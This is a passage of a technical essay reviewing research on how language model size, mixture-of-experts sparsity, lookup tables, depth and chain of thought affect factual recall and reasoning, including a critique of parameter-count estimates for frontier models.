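Benjamin and Lawrence found two faults that made these estimates much too confident. Each wrong answer subtracted a point, and the paper said a model's score on a tier could be negative, but the code raised negative scores to zero. Small models guess wrongly more often, so the error lifted the average score of models under a billion parameters from about −0.39 to 0.05, while models over 500 billion gained little. This flattened the line relating score to size, so a high score corresponded to a much larger model. Benjamin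 and Lawrence also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in, but Greenland, Alaska and Antarctica all have capes of that name.

Correcting both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Removing the floor also widened the 90% prediction interval from a factor of 3.0 to 5.7. Benjamin and Lawrence took the drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to scoring choices, and did not present 1.5 trillion as the true size.

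Li largely agreed. In a comment on their post, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, he wrote that he had produced the paper, code and questions with AI agents in about four days. He also wrote that "no single point estimate is honest", because twelve combinations of reasonable choices gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters.

The revised paper drops the faulty questions that Li's own audit found and no longer penalizes wrong answers. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The data behind the fitted line include open models at only two sizes above a trillion parameters, so even this tenfold range may be too narrow.

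The paper puts Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at about 1.0 trillion parameters. The real figure is about 750 billion, well within the interval. Some of its other estimates are odd. It puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 1.3 trillion without extended reasoning, but the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to Opus 4.8 declining to answer more often, which his scoring treats the same as ignorance.

The size estimates are therefore of little use, but Tang's claim doesn't depend on them. In every check Benjamin and Lawrence ran, recall was related to total size among open models and did not improve over time at a given size.

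### A proposed ceiling on retention

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, report diminishing returns from both larger models and more data, and evidence of an upper bound on how much a model can retain from pretraining alone. They also predict, before training, which facts a model will recall, using a quantity they call Size-dependent Mutual Information (SMI). They searched the training text of 21 public models and 3 of their own, and for models above a billion parameters the predictions accounted for more than 70% of the variation in accuracy.

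An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025), gives the formula. It starts with how often the two halves of a fact, such as a company and its headquarters, appear in the same paragraph. It then adjusts for how common each half is on its own. Apple's headquarters are harder to recall than Nvidia's, for example, because the word "Apple" appears in so many unrelated contexts. After rescaling, each fact gets a value M between 0 and 1, and

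SMI = M^(1 + 1/Φ)

where Φ is the model's size in billions of parameters. Predicted accuracy rises in a straight line with SMI.

For a fact with M = 0.5, SMI is 0.25 at 1 billion parameters, 0.45 at 7 billion and 0.47 at 13 billion. An infinitely large model would reach only 0.5. By this formula, models get almost all the benefit of size by a few tens of billions of parameters, and the limit for each fact depends on the training text.

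The choice of formula guarantees this ceiling, much as Hoffmann and colleagues' formula guarantees that loss keeps falling. The 2025 experiments could not test the ceiling well, because they covered only four models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They also measured the fit separately within each model, where Φ is constant. A good fit within one model shows that M predicts which facts the model recalls, but gives little evidence of how recall changes with size. The 2026 version covers more models, so it is better evidence for diminishing returns.

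Li found that recall of obscure facts kept improving up to the largest open models, which is hard to reconcile with a general ceiling at a few tens of billions of parameters. A ceiling on a particular list of facts is much more plausible, because a model can run out of learnable facts on one list while it still has many others to learn. The 2025 version used a list of 12,468 facts from 15 kinds of relation.

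### Looking facts up instead

Jiang and colleagues see their ceiling as a reason to give models access to outside documents. If a model can look up facts its parameters don't hold, developers might be able to stop adding parameters much earlier.

In closed-book tests, a model must answer questions from its parameters alone, while in open-book tests it also gets a text. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) used closed-book questions to test whether larger models store more knowledge. *NanoKnow* (2026) compared closed-book and open-book accuracy in small models whose training text is public. Closed-book accuracy rose with size. Giving the models a passage that contained the answer multiplied accuracy on one set of questions by 4.4 for the smallest model, 3.2 for the middle one and 2.6 for the largest.

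Lookup therefore replaces a good deal of stored knowledge, and it helps small models most in relative terms. The multiples decline partly because the larger models started from higher scores, however, and they don't show whether the small model caught up. Li also cites Mallen and colleagues (2023), who found that retrieval succeeds on less popular facts that models fail to recall from memory. In that part of the long tail, adding parameters is the least efficient way to improve recall.

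Extra computation is a much weaker substitute. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without extended reasoning before the answer. Reasoning raised recall by an average of 2.3 points, mostly on questions of medium difficulty, and didn't help in the hardest tier. Reasoning can sometimes help a model recover a fact it has partly learned, but the model can't deduce facts like the founding year of a small museum.

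The passages in *NanoKnow* already contained the answers, so the models did not have to decide what to search for or which source to trust, which also takes knowledge. In Tang's example of the software flaw, a model without knowledge of negative lengths has no reason to search for them and may read past the faulty check. Someone who asks when a bridge opened has already identified the missing fact, whereas a model reading unfamiliar code has to recognize that something is missing. Open-book accuracy on trivia doesn't measure how much stored knowledge that recognition takes.

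## Adding experts without adding compute per token

Recall of facts increases with a model's total size, but we can't tell from comparing released models whether reasoning does too. Researchers have also trained series of MoE models that differ only in the number of experts in each layer, which comes closer to testing the knowledge-only reading of Tang's claim.

### One layer, step by step

Suppose a layer represents each token as a list of 1,024 numbers and has eight experts, of which the router picks two. The router holds 1,024 numbers for each expert. To score an expert, it multiplies each of these by the matching number in the token's list and adds up the results. If expert 3 scores 2.0, expert 7 scores 1.0 and the others score less, the layer runs only experts 3 and 7. It then adds their outputs together, giving expert 3 a weight of e² / (e² + e¹), or 0.73, and expert 7 the remaining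 0.27.

If each expert has 6.3 million parameters, the layer stores about 50 million and uses 12.6 million of them on this token. With 256 experts, it would store 1.6 billion and still use 12.6 million. The router would calculate more scores, but this would add very little work.

During training, a penalty discourages the router from sending most tokens to the same few experts. If the router sends each token to two experts and spreads the tokens evenly, each expert processes a quarter of the training tokens when there are eight experts, but only one in 128 when there are 256. Adding experts therefore leaves each one with less training data.

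### Reasoning peaks while loss keeps falling

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, presented as a talk at ICLR 2026. They trained dozens of MoE models with 16 layers, widths of 512, 1,024 or 2,048, and between 8 and 256 experts per layer. The router picked 2, 4, 8 or 16 experts for each token. Every model in the main experiment trained on 125 billion tokens: 43 billion of web text, 32 billion of mathematics, 49 billion of scientific and reference text, and 1 billion of code.

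They tested memorization with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. They tested reasoning with GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, and GSM-Plus, which contains variations on those problems.

As the number of experts grew, the loss on ordinary text fell steadily, and scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag rose. But scores on the arithmetic tests rose at first and then fell. The loss on the correct answers also improved and then worsened, so the decline was not just a result of how the tests are scored.

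Arithmetic accuracy peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. Yokota (2025), one of Nakamura's co-authors, said in a talk on the work that the best ratio is the same for models of any size. If so, accuracy should peak at roughly 256 experts for models of width 512, 64 experts at width 1,024 and 16 experts at width 2,048.

This would help explain why, among models in the study with the same number of active parameters, the sparser ones did better on arithmetic when that number was small and the denser ones did better when it was large. Even with the most experts tested, the narrowest models barely fall to 20 tokens per parameter, so their arithmetic performance has little chance to decline.

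Nakamura and colleagues draw two principles from these results. First, active compute matters for reasoning separately from loss. Among models with the same loss, those that used more compute per token solved more arithmetic problems. Picking more experts for each token also helped at the same number of tokens per parameter. Second, memorization improves as tokens per parameter fall, while reasoning gets worse on either side of an optimal ratio.

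They repeated the experiment with models trained mostly on Python code and tested on short programming tasks. Again, denser models did better once the number of active parameters was large. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to arithmetic. However, these models were trained on the code for four passes, and *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that MoE models overfit more to repeated data.

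### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Post-training has a large role in Tang's argument, but it did not remove the decline when Nakamura and colleagues trained the models further with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that favours attempts scoring above the average for the same problem. They used the GSM8K training problems, with five attempts per problem and 105 training steps. Accuracy rose, but the models with too many parameters still did worse than those near the peak. GRPO on a different set of mathematics problems gave the same pattern.

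They also gave the models more compute when answering, by having each model write 128 separate answers to a problem and taking the most common one as its final answer. This too raised scores but generally did not remove the decline.

There were exceptions. As the number of attempts rose, the decline gradually eased for models that picked eight experts per token but steepened for models that picked two. Nakamura and colleagues also removed GSM8K problems and synthetic imitations of them from the pretraining text. The decline remained before reinforcement learning, but the pattern changed somewhat afterwards, and they left the reason for future work. The finding that reinforcement learning doesn't alter the trend is therefore less secure than the trend itself. About a hundred steps on school arithmetic is also far less post-training than GLM-5.3's extra month on long tasks.

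Activating more experts only at test time didn't reliably help either. One model had trained with two experts per token. Doubling that number at test time sometimes raised its accuracy on a single attempt, but two experts worked best when the model had repeated attempts. Extra active compute seems to help mainly when the model has trained with it.

### A puzzle that more experts cannot solve

Theory suggests that some reasoning problems need wider layers. In *Mixture of Parrots* (2024), Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues consider a problem like using a list of direct flights to check whether a one-stop route exists between two cities. A model has to compare the airports reachable from the origin with those that have a flight to the destination.

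They proved that a one-layer MoE model below a certain width can't solve every case of this problem, however many experts it has. The attention step must fit the information from the list of flights into a limited number of values before any expert processes it. If there are 1,000 airports, the flights from the origin amount to 1,000 yes-or-no answers, and storing them takes at least around 100 values of about 10 bits each. Anything that doesn't fit is lost before the router chooses an expert, and no later calculation can recover it.

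A dense model whose width equals the number of airports can solve the problem. An MoE model with the same total number of parameters is narrower by a factor of the square root of the number of experts, so with 64 experts it is an eighth as wide. Past a certain number of experts, the MoE model is too narrow to solve the problem.

Memorization works differently because the router can divide the examples among the experts. If a model must learn arbitrary labels for a million examples and has 100 experts, each expert needs to learn only about 10,000 of them. Jelassi and colleagues proved that an MoE model can memorize such data with far fewer active parameters than a dense model needs.

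The impossibility result covers models with one layer and one active expert per token. Real models have dozens of layers and can write out intermediate steps, so they have many chances to gather information that didn't fit the first time. The theorem also concerns width, which is only one part of active compute. It shows that total parameters can't always replace width, but it doesn't give a size at which a real model would stop benefiting from more experts.

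Small trained models behaved roughly as the theory suggests. Jelassi and colleagues trained 12-layer models to memorize phone books of up to three million entries, and found that capacity followed total parameters. An MoE model with 42 million active parameters memorized more than a dense model with ten times as many parameters. When they trained models to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 50 points, adding experts gave no consistent improvement, and accuracy followed active parameters much more closely than total parameters.

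They also trained 20-layer language models, mostly with 8 to 64 experts per layer, on about 63 billion tokens of either general text or mathematics. The MoE models roughly matched dense models of the same total size on trivia questions but scored lower on commonsense and mathematics tests.

That gap is weaker evidence for Tang's claim than it looks, because a dense model with the same total size uses far more compute per token. An MoE model could gain a lot from its extra experts and still perform worse than the dense model. Jelassi and colleagues reported a result closer to the claim, that reasoning performance levelled off as they added experts, but they too kept the amount of training text fixed.

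The two groups disagree on which tests measure reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues classify HellaSwag as a memorization test, and found that scores on it kept rising with more experts. Jelassi and colleagues classify it as a commonsense reasoning test. Choosing a plausible next sentence, as HellaSwag requires, probably takes both memorization and reasoning, so a result for "reasoning" can depend on how the researchers sorted the tests.

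### Too many parameters or too little text

Nakamura and colleagues trained every model in the main experiment on the same text, so adding parameters lowered the number of tokens per parameter. The table shows this for their models of width 1,024 with two active experts per token. Its figures include only the experts' parameters and hold if the router spreads tokens evenly.

| Experts per layer | Total expert parameters | Active expert parameters | Tokens per expert parameter | Tokens reaching each expert |
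|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 billion | 0.2 billion | 155 | 31 billion |
| 16 | 1.6 billion | 0.2 billion | 78 | 16 billion |
| 64 | 6.4 billion | 0.2 billion | 19 | 3.9 billion |
| 256 | 25.8 billion | 0.2 billion | 5 | 1 billion |

In this experiment, the peak at 6 billion parameters is also a peak at 20 tokens per parameter, so the limit could be either size itself or a shortage of text. With a trillion tokens of similar text, the peak would stay at about 6 billion parameters if size is the limit, but move to about 50 billion if the shortage of text is. Nakamura and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They write that reasoning suffers when too many experts share too few tokens, and that more text could make sparser models the better choice even for reasoning.

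GLM-5 was trained on about 38 tokens per total parameter, so in its case this explanation counts against a threshold. If 20 were also the best ratio at its scale, Z.ai could have nearly doubled the model's total parameters on the same text before its reasoning began to suffer. The result that seems to support Tang's claim would then favour a larger model. This is an enormous extrapolation, though, and nobody has shown that the ratio holds at that scale.

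Nakamura and colleagues trained one model, with 16 experts and a width of 2,048, on a trillion tokens. It scored 53.5% on TriviaQA, up from 27.9% for the same model trained on 125 billion tokens, but its GSM8K score rose only from 31.8% to 36.3%. The longer run used mostly general web text. Judging by the sizes of the sources they list, total text rose eightfold while mathematical text only about doubled, so a shortage of mathematical text may still have limited reasoning. They trained only one model size this way, so the comparison can't show whether the peak moved.

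The training settings may also have contributed to the decline. Nakamura and colleagues used the same peak learning rate throughout the main experiment, but *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026), which covers 1,800 training runs, finds that the best learning rate and batch size change with sparsity. Nakamura and colleagues also found that the learning rate affects arithmetic scores even when loss is the same. They tested several learning rates, but only on models with 16 experts, so a poor choice could have held back the models with 128 or 256. As with the weight decay in Kim and colleagues' experiments, better settings might move the peak.

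### Knowledge and code in dense models

Evidence from dense models also supports the idea that reasoning needs more data than memorization. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets. At each budget, they looked for the model size with the lowest error on the correct answers to knowledge questions, and did the same for programming tasks, their stand-in for reasoning.

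Larger models trained on less text did best on knowledge questions, while smaller models trained on more text did best on code. Part of this difference came from the training mixture, which was about 58% factual material and 20% code. When Roberts and colleagues raised the share of code, the best model size for code rose. But even with equal shares of factual material and code, the best model size was larger for knowledge than for code.

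Nakamura and colleagues compared MoE models, found the peak near 20 tokens per parameter and ran the reinforcement learning experiment. Summaries of Tang's essay wrongly credit the MoE comparisons to Roberts and colleagues, whose models were all dense.

Roberts and colleagues could not vary total parameters separately from compute per token. They measured how best to divide a budget, so their results bear on Tang's claim when it is read as a claim about dividing a budget. Even if a task benefits more from extra text than from extra parameters at a given budget, it may still benefit from a larger model when the budget grows. The best size they measured also depended on the text used to judge the models. At the smallest budget, changing only that text could shift the best size by more than 30%, and by almost 50% for some training mixtures.

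### When the amount of text can grow

Some other MoE experiments fix the total training compute and let the amount of text vary. A sparser model uses less compute per token, so it can train on more tokens within the same budget. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained models at Apple with up to 98% of the experts idle for each token, at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOPs. At every budget, sparser models had lower loss when compared at the best size for each level of sparsity. As sparsity increased, the best model had more total parameters, fewer active ones and more training text. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) repeats the experiment with new models and finds the same pattern at all five of its budgets.

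The case for making models sparser as compute increases depends on whether their total size can grow too. When Abnar and colleagues held total size fixed, the best sparsity generally fell as the compute budget grew. (One summary point in their paper states the opposite, but their fitted curves and more detailed analysis show a fall.) A developer with limited memory and plenty of compute should therefore use a larger share of the model for each token. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (Liew, Shinzato and Dong, 2026) similarly recommends making the model as large as memory allows while keeping it as dense as the compute limit permits.

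Abnar and colleagues also fitted a formula for loss, which is approximately

L = 0.94 + 16,600/N^0.60 + 5,460/D^0.40 + 0.46(1 − S)^0.17 + 17.3/((1 − S)N)^0.16

N is the total number of parameters and S is the share of experts that are idle, so (1 − S)N is roughly the number of active parameters. When a developer adds experts without using more of them per token, the last term barely changes, but the term before it shrinks. For a model with 10 billion total parameters and 90% of its experts idle, doubling the number of experts lowers the predicted loss by about 0.04 nats with the same text and the same compute per token.

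Like the Chinchilla formula, this one has no threshold, partly because of the form the researchers chose. Its R² was 99% on the models used to estimate it, but only 68% on the sparsest models, which the researchers had held back.

In Abnar and colleagues' models, loss predicted scores on knowledge and language tests equally well at all levels of sparsity. On reading comprehension, denser models did better than sparse ones with the same loss. Abnar and colleagues suspect that the sparse models did too little computation per token. Nakamura and colleagues found that more computation per token gave a similar advantage in arithmetic, but Jelassi and colleagues found that dense and MoE models with the same loss did about equally well on reasoning tests. The advantage of more computation per token at equal loss may therefore depend on the task and the training recipe.

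Sparse models might make up for the missing computation by writing longer answers. Abnar and colleagues tested this with released Qwen models on GSM8K, varying the length of the example solutions to control how much each model wrote. The one MoE model they tried gained more accuracy per extra word than they would expect from dense models with the same number of active parameters. One MoE model is weak evidence, but the experiment does test longer reasoning, which voting among 128 answers doesn't because it only adds more attempts.

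### A lookup table that also improves reasoning

A lookup table is another way to add idle parameters. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, January 2026) describes Engram, a design from Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that gives an MoE model a large table of stored vectors. At certain layers, the model uses the last two or three tokens to find entries in the table, and a small calculation based on the context determines how much of the retrieved material to add. For example, the words "Alexander the Great" can retrieve stored information about that name. The table can grow without adding computation because the model reads the same number of entries for each token, whatever the table's size.

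If total parameters only store knowledge, a bigger lookup table should improve recall but not reasoning. Cheng and colleagues trained four models, each with 3.8 billion active parameters, on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. In the table below, BBH is a collection of varied reasoning tasks, MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks. Scores are percentages.

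| | Dense | MoE | MoE with lookup table | MoE with larger table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 4.1 billion | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
| Tokens per total parameter | 64 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Loss on held-out text | 1.768 | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| TriviaQA | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| BBH | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K | 35.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| MATH | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
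| HumanEval | 26.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

The step from the dense model to the plain MoE is the hardest to explain if extra total parameters only improve knowledge. Total parameters grew more than sixfold while active parameters and training text stayed the same, and GSM8K rose by 23 points, more than TriviaQA's 16. At this scale, the extra idle parameters clearly helped with more than trivia. The MoE model had only 10 tokens per parameter, half of Nakamura and colleagues' best ratio, and with just two sizes we can't tell whether an intermediate size would have scored higher still.

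Adding the lookup table improved the scores again, by more on BBH than on TriviaQA. Cheng and colleagues made room for it by cutting the selectable experts per layer from 72 to 55, which kept the total at 26.7 billion parameters. The comparison therefore shows that some of those parameters were better used in a table than in experts, but it isn't evidence that adding parameters helps.

The larger table does test that, since it added about 13 billion parameters and almost nothing else changed. Scores on BBH and GSM8K rose by about two points each, MATH stayed flat and HumanEval fell by 2.4 points. The standard error on HumanEval is nearly four points, so that fall may be chance, and the GSM8K rise is not much larger than chance could produce. Cheng and colleagues attribute the uneven results to too little training, because the larger model's lead in loss was still widening when training stopped.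 In a smaller experiment, they added a table to a 3-billion-parameter model, and loss on held-out text fell steadily as the table grew to about 13 billion parameters.

Cheng and colleagues also switched off the table in a trained model to see what the table stored. The model kept only 29% of its original score on TriviaQA but 93% on a Chinese reading comprehension test. The facts therefore seem to be mostly in the table, while the ability to understand a passage seems to be mostly in the rest of the model. Switching off part of a trained model disrupts it in ways that didn't occur during training, so they relied on tests at these two extremes rather than tests that mix abilities.

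They attribute the better reasoning to computation freed up by storage. Without a table, a model uses its first several layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to one person. If it can look the name up, it can use those layers for something else. They found that the fifth layer of the Engram model represented names much as the twelfth layer of the plain MoE did, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove that the freed layers caused the better scores.

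If the explanation is right, Tang is correct that effective depth matters for reasoning, but adding total parameters can increase it indirectly. Storage and reasoning would then compete for the same layers, and a model that stores more could reason better even about problems that need no additional facts.

The extra storage can also have little effect on speed. Cheng and colleagues attached a table of 100 billion parameters to an 8-billion-parameter dense model and kept the table in ordinary computer memory instead of the scarcer memory on the AI chip. The model produced text only 2.8% more slowly.

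## What more layers per forward pass can do

Cheng and colleagues suggested that their lookup table improved reasoning because it freed early layers for other work. This would help only if the model otherwise had too few layers, which it might. A model processes all the tokens of a prompt at once, but it runs its layers one after another, each using the output of the one before. If one step of a problem needs the result of another, the model has to do it in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit into one forward pass. Adding experts doesn't raise this limit, since a model with 256 experts per layer runs no more layers in succession than one with 8.

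### Following a chain of pointers

Suppose a prompt contains a list of numbered notes, each pointing to an earlier one. Note 9 points to note 7, note 7 to note 4, note 4 to note 2, and note 2 to note 1. The task is to start at note 9 and follow four pointers. A person would read the notes one at a time and arrive at note 1. A model that worked the same way would need a layer for each lookup, so a chain of 16 pointers would take about 16 layers.

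A transformer (the layered design that nearly all language models use) can use a faster method, because every note can do a lookup in every layer. In the first layer, each note copies the pointer from the note it names. Note 9 now holds 4, which is two steps along its chain, and note 4 holds 1. In the second layer, note 9 copies what note 4 holds and gets 1, the correct answer. The number of steps each note reaches doubles with each layer, so following 16 pointers takes four rounds of lookups.

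Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a version in which the model must first work out where each token points. They proved that about log₂ k + 2 layers are enough to follow k pointers. They also trained small models with two to six layers, and the results matched the formula. Four layers could follow up to 4 pointers, five layers up to 8, and six layers up to 16. The trained models' attention patterns also resembled the doubling method.

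By this formula, a chain of twenty steps, like the one in Tang's software flaw, needs only six layers, and GLM-5.3 has 78. If tracing a value through a program only required following pointers, depth would not limit the model.

But doubling works only if the model can combine later steps before it has the results of earlier ones. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, designed a task that prevents this. Each lookup also needs a number that appears only at the end of the prompt, and the lookup tables appear in the reverse of the order in which the model needs them. Tokens can draw only on earlier text, so the tokens in the tables never receive the numbers. They prove that a model with L layers can't carry out L such steps on long inputs unless it is very wide, while a small model with one more layer can. Tracing a value through code is probably closer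 to this task, because what a function does often depends on the value it receives.

The proof doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture, but it has almost no bearing on models of realistic size. For two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, it rules out only models in which the product of the number of attention heads, the numbers per head and the bits per number is less than about 1.06, and no real model is that small.

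Size may also make up for missing depth on small problems. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single layer can't reliably combine two table lookups when the tables have more entries than the layer has parameters. The proof leaves open whether a large enough layer could combine them.

### How depth has to grow with the input

Some problems need more layers as the input gets longer. One example is working out where each of five cups ends up after a long series of shuffles described in the prompt. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) explains that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve such problems at every length, provided that two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. Most computer scientists believe they are, but nobody has proved it. Extra width is a poor substitute for extra layers, because the width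 would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the input length.

The number of layers needed grows only slowly with the size of the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to track n shuffles (the brackets mean rounding up). By this formula, 45 layers are enough for a thousand shuffles and 85 for a million. GLM-5.3's 78 layers would be enough for about 262,000. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers can determine whether a route connects two points in a network of n points, given n³ blank tokens as working space. For 128 points, the method uses 32 layers and about two million blank tokens.

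These results describe what some set of parameters could do, but training may not find that set. They also assume idealized attention that attends only to the best-matching tokens, and numerical precision that grows with input length.

Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary models on a shuffling task with five objects and measured the longest sequence on which each model was at least 95% accurate. With the width fixed at 512, each doubling of the sequence length took about five more layers. With the depth fixed at 6 layers, each doubling of the width added only about seven shuffles to the sequence length.

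According to Merrill and Sabharwal's fitted lines, a model with 6 layers and a width of 512 can track about 23 shuffles. Doubling its width or quadrupling its depth would quadruple the number of parameters in its layers, but the extra width extends its reach to about 30 shuffles and the extra depth to about 310. On this task, the arrangement of the parameters matters far more than their number, as Tang's account would predict. But Merrill and Sabharwal chose the task because, in theory, it should be hard for shallow models, and most reasoning problems may not be like this.

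### Writing the steps out

A chain of thought lets a model run more layers in succession than a single forward pass allows. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so the first layer can use a result from the last layer of the previous pass. A 78-layer model that writes 100 tokens before answering can run up to 7,800 layers in succession.

For many problems, writing out intermediate steps can completely substitute for more layers. Chen, Peng and Wu proved that a small one-layer model can solve their task if it writes out each step. Sanford and colleagues found that a one-layer model can also follow k pointers this way, but it needs at least k written tokens unless it is very wide. A deeper model can follow them in about log₂ k layers.

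Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, give a more general rule by comparing chain of thought with looped models, which run the same layers several times before producing a token. For example, a model might have to work out the winner of every match in a knockout tournament with 1,024 players, which has 1,023 matches but only ten rounds. With chain of thought, the model can settle one match per token, so it needs about a thousand tokens. A looped model can settle a whole round in parallel, so it needs about ten loops, but it has to be wide enough to handle all the matches in a round. If every match depended on the one before, looping would lose its advantage, because both methods would need about one step per match.

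A model using chain of thought usually picks each token partly at random, so it can try many possibilities and estimate how many solutions a problem has. Xu and Sato proved that looped models without randomness can't match chain of thought on some problems of this kind.

Tasks like tracing a value through twenty functions suit step-by-step writing, because each step depends on the last and its result usually fits in a few words. A developer can therefore give a model more sequential steps by training it to write longer answers, without adding layers or parameters, but each answer then takes more time and computation.

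In the Q Labs post *Computational depth is all you need*, Vegesna and Dahal (2026) argue that reasoning through written tokens wastes information. By their estimate, the last layer holds about 100,000 bits for each token, but the written token carries only about 17. These numbers overstate the loss, because later tokens can still use attention to read what earlier layers computed for previous tokens. But a result that appears only in the last layer can reach the first layer of the next pass only through the written token. Vegesna and Dahal still want developers to scale chains of thought as well as depth, because people can read a chain of thought to check a model's reasoning.

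Experiments show that trained models still often need to write out intermediate steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught models pairs of new facts and asked questions that needed both. Without a chain of thought, the models often failed to combine facts they had learned in separate documents, even though their layers should easily have room for two steps. They succeeded when both facts were in the same document or prompt, or when they had learned one of the facts in pretraining. A model therefore has to learn to use its layers for a given problem, as well as have enough of them.

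Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how much models can do without writing out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about three minutes, and this task length has been doubling roughly every year. The 95% interval for the doubling time is wide, from 167 to 691 days. We don't know the depth or size of OpenAI's models, so we can't tell whether the improvement comes from more layers, more parameters or better training.

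### Depth against width at the same size

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a model's loss depends on its total size and hardly at all on its shape. If depth mattered much for predicting most text, models with equal parameter counts but different depths should have differed more in loss.

But depth could easily affect reasoning without showing up in the loss. *Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which a model's shape had little effect on pretraining loss but a strong effect on task performance after fine-tuning. It also cites a comparison by Google's Gemma team of two models with 9 billion parameters, in which the deeper one did better on every benchmark, though the team gave few details of the test.

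McLeish and colleagues trained 22 models, with 50 million to 2 billion parameters and 3 to 80 layers, on 350 billion tokens each. For the same number of FLOPs, the deeper models had lower loss and made fewer errors on benchmarks, but they took much longer to train on common open-source software. Chips can split the work of a wide layer, but they can't start on a layer until the previous one has finished. A developer who pays for chips by the hour may therefore prefer a wider model even if a deeper one would reach a lower loss with the same FLOPs.

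Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, reached the opposite conclusion about loss. They trained 30 models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that adding layers past a certain depth increased the loss. In their largest comparison, a 64-layer model had a loss of 2.417, compared with 2.298 for a wider 32-layer model. They attribute this to the training signal weakening as it passes back from the last layer to the first, so that the earliest layers of a deep model learn little.

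The gap of 0.12 nats is large, and the difference in model size can't explain it. The paper gives two parameter counts for the 64-layer model, 6.38 and 7.08 billion, and the model's width and depth fit the first. At 6.38 billion, it is about 7% smaller than the 32-layer model, which by the Chinchilla formula would raise the loss by only about 0.005 nats.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Fahim and Karim trained each model only once and used the same peak learning rate for every shape, although a deep, narrow model may need a different rate from a shallow, wide one. Their small models also don't show a clear turning point. At a width of 512, the loss was 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32. With only one run each, some of this variation could be chance.

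They also propose a formula for the critical depth, and use it to suggest that GPT-3, with 96 layers, should have had about 23. But their own best 3-billion-parameter model had 40 layers, and the formula gives about 19 for a model of that width. The results are reasonable evidence that very deep models train badly under an ordinary recipe, but they don't establish a general limit on useful depth.

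### Training deeper models

Vegesna and Dahal agree that ordinary transformers make poor use of extra layers, but they think developers should fix this rather than accept it. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, they point out that leading models still have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had in 2020. Parameter counts and training datasets have grown by orders of magnitude since then. Most of the progress in reasoning since GPT-3 must therefore have come from something other than added layers. More layers might still help, since developers have hardly tried them.

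Each layer adds its output to a running total for each token. A common explanation for the poor returns is that this total grows from layer to layer, so later layers change it by a smaller and smaller fraction. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tested two remedies in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, the paper behind much of the Q Labs post. The first, a boundary operator, rescales the total at certain points and adds back the output of an earlier block of layers. The second, model growth, starts training with a shallower model and copies its middle layers partway through to deepen it, so the early part of training uses less compute.

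The table shows how much compute an ordinary transformer would need to reach the same loss as each variant, at a budget of about 10²⁰ FLOPs.

| Variant | Compute an ordinary model would need |
|---|---|
| More layers, no other change | 1.08 times as much |
| Boundary operator, same size and depth | 1.25 times |
| Operator and growth, reusing the same layers | 1.36 times |
| Operator and growth, with new layers | 1.55 times |

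Extra layers alone therefore helped very little, and their advantage didn't increase with scale. Most of the improvement came from changes that helped the model use its layers. The third variant is the most relevant to Tang's claim because it stores no more parameters than the ordinary model.

The advantage of the last variant grows with compute. On a second collection of web text it reached 1.6 times at 10²⁰ FLOPs, and Vegesna and Dahal project 3.1 times at 10²⁶. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues checked the trend by training a 7.4-billion-parameter model with about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and its loss was slightly lower than they had predicted. This tests a short extrapolation well, but the projection is for about 80,000 times more compute than that model used.

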